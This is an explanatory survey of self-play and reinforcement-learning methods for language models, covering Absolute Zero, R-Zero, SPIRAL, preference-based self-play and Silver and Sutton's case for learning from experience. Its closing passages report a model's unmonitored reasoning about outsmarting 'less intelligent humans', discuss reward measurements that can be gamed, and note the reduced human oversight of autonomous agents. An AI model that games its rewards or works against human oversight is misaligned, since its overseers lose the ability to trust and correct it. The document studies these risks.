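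An assistant depends on people even more than Diplodocus does in one respect, because people also judge whether its answers are good. The rules of Diplomacy define success, so Diplodocus needs human games only to predict the other players. But a user can clear up a misunderstanding in the next message, and a player in no-press Diplomacy cannot. The analogy also weakens when a program can check the work, as with code that has to pass a set of tests, because the result doesn't depend on who asked for it.

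## Self-play in language models

The rules of chess and Go determine who wins, but self-play in language needs another way to judge which attempts succeed. Researchers have used programs, majority votes among the model's own answers, and learned judges. The choice affects which tasks a model can train on and how long it can train before it starts reinforcing its own errors.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: no example solutions

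DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to reason at length without any demonstrations of reasoning, though it is not a self-play system. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) explains that training started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer to each problem. A program then checked the answer or ran the code, and rewarded the model for correct results and for following the required format.

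The RL algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which several of the systems below also use. The policy answers each problem several times, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%.

People still supplied the problems and the correct answers. The model's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek trained a second model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how training began with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, followed by a round of RL, more SFT on about 800,000 samples, and a last round of RL that included rewards from preference models. DeepSeek went back to demonstrations and comparisons for qualities that a program could not check.

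### Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed the human-written problems as well. One model plays two roles, a proposer that invents programming tasks and a solver that attempts them. Every task consists of a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. Suppose the program adds up the even numbers in a list, the input is [3, 4, 8] and the output is 12. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest:

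- Deduction: given the program and [3, 4, 8], predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and 12, find an input that produces it. The list [12] would also be correct.
- Induction: given several inputs with their outputs and a short description, write a program that also works on inputs the solver has not seen.

The loop starts from a single program, which returns its input. In each round, the proposer looks at a few earlier tasks and writes a program and an input that differ from them. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description. Python then runs the program and rejects it if it crashes, uses software packages that could do damage, or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the result becomes the correct answer, and the task joins the collection that the proposer draws examples from. The solver then attempts the task, and Python checks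 the attempt.

The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the share s of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75. If it succeeds in all eight or in none, the proposer receives nothing. The reward is highest, at 0.875, when the solver succeeds only once in eight attempts, although Zhao and colleagues describe the formula as favouring moderate difficulty. Both roles also lose points for badly formatted answers. Training compares each reward with the average for the same role and type of task, then updates the single network that plays both roles.

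Python computes the answer to each task, so the proposer cannot gain by writing a task with a wrong answer. Python's answers give the loop information from outside the network, as the results of finished games do in AlphaZero.

Absolute Zero trained a version of Qwen2.5 7B that had already learned from a large amount of code. The model's average score on maths and coding tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. Its maths score rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on code. Six models trained on selected programming problems gained an average of just 0.65 points in maths, but the comparison is a little unfair because four of them started from a version of Qwen that was already much better at maths. The other two started from the same coding model as Absolute Zero and gained only 3.6 and 4.6 points.

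### SPIRAL: reasoning practice from simple games

In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a language model plays noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a simple trading game against itself. The rules of each game decide the winner, as they do in Go. The model writes out its reasoning before every move and receives a reward only at the end of the game. The researchers wanted to know whether this practice would help with maths and science problems.

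Self-play raised Qwen3 4B's average on eight reasoning tests from 34.0 to 44.5. The researchers also trained a copy to imitate 25,000 records of the larger Qwen3 32B playing the same games, and it reached 39.7. For a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers, self-play raised the average from 60.4 to 61.8, while imitation lowered it to 58.3. The demonstrations all came from Qwen3 32B, so using better players might have narrowed the gap.

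Gains in reasoning depended on the opponent. A copy trained against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning no games to winning 62.5% of them, but improved less at reasoning than one trained by self-play, apparently because it had learned to exploit one fixed opponent. Training against random moves did not improve reasoning, which is evidence against the idea that any RL would have brought out the same abilities.

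Liu and colleagues' method depends on keeping a separate average reward for each role in each game, because moving first in noughts and crosses is an advantage and poker players have different information. If the first player averages 0.3 and the second −0.3, a win worth 1 counts as 0.7 above average for the first player and 1.3 for the second. Without these separate averages, the model gradually stopped reasoning. Its explanations shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning fell from 44% to 40%.

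It is less clear why noughts and crosses should help with algebra. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to classify the model's reasoning and found that the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games late in training and in 71% of maths solutions. This fits their view that habits carry over from games to maths, but the same pattern might appear if the model simply wrote out its reasoning more often after training.

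### R-Zero: majority vote in place of a program

Most maths problems in ordinary language do not come with a program that computes the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, let the model vote instead. Two copies of a base model take the roles of challenger and solver. The challenger writes a maths question, the solver answers it ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the challenger earns

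reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree, and zero when they all do. The solver then trains on questions where between three and seven of its ten answers agreed, with a reward for matching the majority.

Qwen3 4B's maths average rose from 42.6 to 49.1 after three rounds. When it was then trained on labelled problems, it scored 2.35 points higher than when it was trained on those problems alone, so the self-made questions added something the human data did not.

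Further rounds made the models worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model fell to 46.5 in the fourth. The majority answers became less reliable as the questions got harder. In the first round, 79% of them matched GPT-4o's answers, but only 63% did in the third. If six of ten answers to a question are 12 and the correct answer is 15, the solver is rewarded for answering 12, and the mistake becomes more common in the next vote.

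In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the decline continued for much longer. Their run of R-Zero with the same model started at 46.2 on their version of the tests, peaked at 49.1 in round three and dropped to 34.6 by round ten. By then, the majority answer was correct for only 2% of the valid questions.

They trace much of the damage to invalid questions. GPT-5.6-Sol judged 76.5% of the challenger's questions valid in round one but only 39.5% in round five. The others had missing conditions, contradictions or ambiguous terms. Huang and colleagues had expected their filter to remove such questions, but it made the problem worse. Only 28% of the questions that passed it in round five were valid, probably because ambiguous questions split the solver's answers and the system treats that split as a sign of useful difficulty.

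To test whether invalid questions harm training, Li and colleagues trained two copies of the model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. The copy trained on the original version, which had 507 invalid questions, scored 46.5. The other copy scored 49.9 after training on a version in which GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired those questions. The questions had also become repetitive, with three types making up 60% of a sample from round five. R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares wording, so the challenger could avoid it by rewording the same question.

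R-Quest teaches the solver to reject invalid questions and uses a fixed copy of the base model to detect repeated ones. It was still improving slightly after ten rounds, with a best score of 51.9. But the method used outside information, because before the loop began, the solver learned to recognise invalid questions from examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model.

### Whether the proposer needs training

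Much of the benefit of self-play seems to come from the solver's practice rather than from two learners pushing each other forward. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, starting from the plain version of Qwen2.5 7B, the average score rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained both roles. In R-Zero, training the solver on questions from an untrained challenger produced about a third of the gain.

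*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) leaves the task generator fixed. The generator writes and alters tasks, the current solver scores them, and a selection rule keeps those that suit the solver. This method matched R-Zero's reasoning performance in less than half the training time. A model needs problems of the right difficulty, but searching for them with a fixed generator may be enough.

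### Two answers and a judge

A judge can compare two poems or two pieces of advice, even though no program can pick the better one and a majority vote makes little sense. The policy writes both, so it plays against itself. SPIN instead compares the policy's answers with demonstrations.

Ordinary RLHF gives every answer a single score, which cannot represent circular preferences. These can arise even when each labeller is consistent. Suppose a third of labellers rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

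No set of scores fits, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. If labellers compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. If they compare A with B more often than the other pairs, A gets the highest score. RL may then train the policy to answer A nearly every time, although two thirds of labellers prefer C to A.

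A policy that gives each answer a third of the time cannot be beaten. Against an opponent that always answers A, it wins

⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅓ × ⅔ = ½

The three terms correspond to the times the policy answers A (a tie), B and C. By symmetry, the result is the same against an opponent that answers B, C or any mixture. An opponent can beat an uneven mix. For example, if the policy answers A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, an opponent that always answers C wins 54% of the time.

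An equilibrium policy exists for any set of preferences over a finite number of answers. When two policies compete, one's win rate is always 1 minus the other's, so the contest is a two-player zero-sum game and von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. Both sides can choose from the same answers, so neither has an advantage, and the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy.

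*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) made this equilibrium the goal of training. It keeps a KL penalty but replaces the reward model with a preference model, which predicts which of two answers people would choose. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Gokul Swamy and colleagues showed that one policy can play both sides of the game, because the two sides are identical. The policy makes several attempts, and the reward for each is the share of the others that it beats, so an attempt that beats three of four others earns 0.75. On simulated movement tasks, this method learned more efficiently than methods with a reward model and coped with circular preferences.

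*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models. Each round aims for

new π(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) × exp(η × P(y beats π))

where P(y beats π) is the chance that the judge prefers y to an answer from the current policy, and η sets the size of the step. At the equal mix, every answer wins half the time, so all the probabilities grow by the same factor and nothing changes after rescaling. Away from it, the policy can circle, moving from A towards C, then B, then A again. The theoretical guarantee therefore applies to the average of the policies over many rounds.

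Wu and colleagues trained an instruction-following version of Mistral 7B on about 60,000 prompts without example answers. On a standard test of instruction following, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 17.1% to 28.5%. The gain does not show that cycles in preferences were a problem, since training on fresh answers also helps methods that assume each answer has a single score. A small model trained on existing preference data judged the answers, so human comparisons still indirectly determined which ones won.

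Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, have the model write the prompts as well. In one role it writes instructions that are hard to answer well, and in the other it answers them. They report that this improved Llama 3.2 3B, already trained to follow instructions, more on instruction-following tests than training on existing data did. The reward came mainly from an existing reward model, which was trained on preference data that others had collected, so "data-free" describes only the prompts and answers. The full version added a score that the model gave to its own exchanges, which helps to keep the prompts from turning into nonsense.

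A policy can over-optimise against a fixed judge, as it can against any reward model. *J-Zero* (2026) retrains the judge within the self-play loop, using preference pairs produced there. This keeps the judge trained on the policy's latest answers, but if no outside source corrects those pairs, the judge's errors may persist, much as wrong majority votes do in R-Zero.

### What "zero data" leaves out

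In these papers, "zero data" refers to the training after pretraining. All the systems here, except in the experiment in the next part, began with a model already trained on a vast amount of human text, including worked maths solutions and code. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains search agents on questions they write themselves, also relies on an external search environment during training.

The gains depend heavily on the starting model. Each method in the table used its own set of tests, so the scores are comparable only within a method.

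| Method | Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Absolute Zero | Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3 4B | 42.6 | 49.1 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3 8B | 48.6 | 53.7 |
| R-Zero | OctoThinker 3B | 26.6 | 29.3 |
| R-Zero | OctoThinker 8B | 36.4 | 38.5 |
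| SPIRAL | Qwen3 4B | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| SPIRAL | Qwen3 8B | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| SPIRAL | OctoThinker 8B | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| SPIRAL | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 |

Qwen models gain much more from self-play than Llama models of similar size. R-Zero used OctoThinker, a Llama model with extra pretraining, because RL had worked poorly on Llama directly. Earlier training on code also helped. The coding version of Qwen2.5 7B started Absolute Zero training 3.6 points behind the plain version in maths and finished 0.7 points ahead.

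Some of the improvement probably comes from bringing out abilities the model had already gained in pretraining, as with InstructGPT. After Absolute Zero training, the base Qwen2.5 7B model averaged 46.8, while Qwen's own conventionally trained instruction-following version averaged 46.7. Self-play reached that level without any example answers, but did not clearly exceed it on these tests.

### Pretraining from random parameters

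*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) trains two networks from random parameters instead of starting with a pretrained model. One network, the generator, writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and a simulated machine runs them. The other, the learner, trains to predict each byte of the output from the bytes before it. This is the usual pretraining loss, applied to program outputs instead of human text. Any sequence of instructions will run, so the generator cannot produce an invalid program.

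The researchers calculate how training on a new output would change the learner's parameters, and compare this with how the parameters have changed since the halfway point of training so far. The generator's reward is large when the two changes are in the same direction. Output the learner has mastered would hardly change the parameters, and the changes from random bytes should have no consistent direction. Rewarding the generator for output that is hard to predict would fail, because random bytes are the hardest to predict and contain nothing to learn.

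The learner became better at predicting real text, images, speech, melodies, code and DNA, although it had trained on none of them. Its loss followed

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computing and E is a floor that more computing cannot lower. For text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much computing removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor. Programs drawn at random from the same language produced much slower progress. In 164 million random programs, the researchers found none that generated a Fibonacci-like sequence, while the trained generator had found one by round 512.

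The learner could also pick up simple rules from examples in its input. It reversed strings, looked up entries in a small dictionary and followed a series of storage operations with nearly 100% accuracy. It learned to add numbers and find the largest or smallest.

Self-play before ordinary pretraining reduced the real data needed to converge from 588 million to 421 million tokens for images, and from 496 million to 320 million for recorded sounds. Its advantage in loss had shrunk considerably by the end of training.

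These experiments are small, with models below 25 million parameters. Data from a hand-designed grammar gave better results on text and code but worse results on images and sound. Human data also played a minor role, because the researchers chose training settings partly by measuring loss on real text and DNA. More fundamentally, a model cannot learn from generated programs that Canberra is the capital of Australia, however long it trains. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish such facts from general patterns such as repetition and nesting, and do not see their method as a replacement for natural data.

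### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people can bring a system close to human ability in many fields. But high-quality human data, they say, is running out and cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made. Human ratings have a similar limit, because raters may mark down ideas they do not recognise as good. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn mainly by acting over long periods and observing what happens, with rewards based on measurable results such as exam scores, a user's heart rate or carbon dioxide levels.

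Silver left Google DeepMind and founded a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue superintelligence through RL. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion in April 2026.

One objection is that measurements can be as easy to exploit as a reward model. A low resting heart rate is a sign of fitness, but a drug can lower it without improving fitness. Silver and Sutton propose that users say what they want and that a network uses their feedback to adjust how it combines the measurements. This brings back human judgement, but of goals and outcomes instead of individual answers.

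Gathering experience outside a computer is also slow. AlphaZero could play millions of chess games in hours, while one trial of a diet or a teaching method takes weeks, and nobody can reset the participants. The essay describes this slowness as a partial safety benefit because it limits how fast a system could improve itself.

Results so far also favour starting from human data and then going beyond it. DeepMind's AlphaProof, the essay's own example, first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more through RL. AlphaStar played StarCraft very badly when it had no human games to learn from. An agent that works with people also has to learn their conventions, which Diplomacy programs could not discover by self-play.

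Less human data may also mean less human oversight. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods, and that systems which reason less like people may be harder to understand. Zhao and colleagues saw a small warning sign in Absolute Zero when their Llama model, while working on a task, wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One strange passage is little evidence of a goal, but the reward came only from Python's checks, which did not cover the reasoning the model wrote before its answer.
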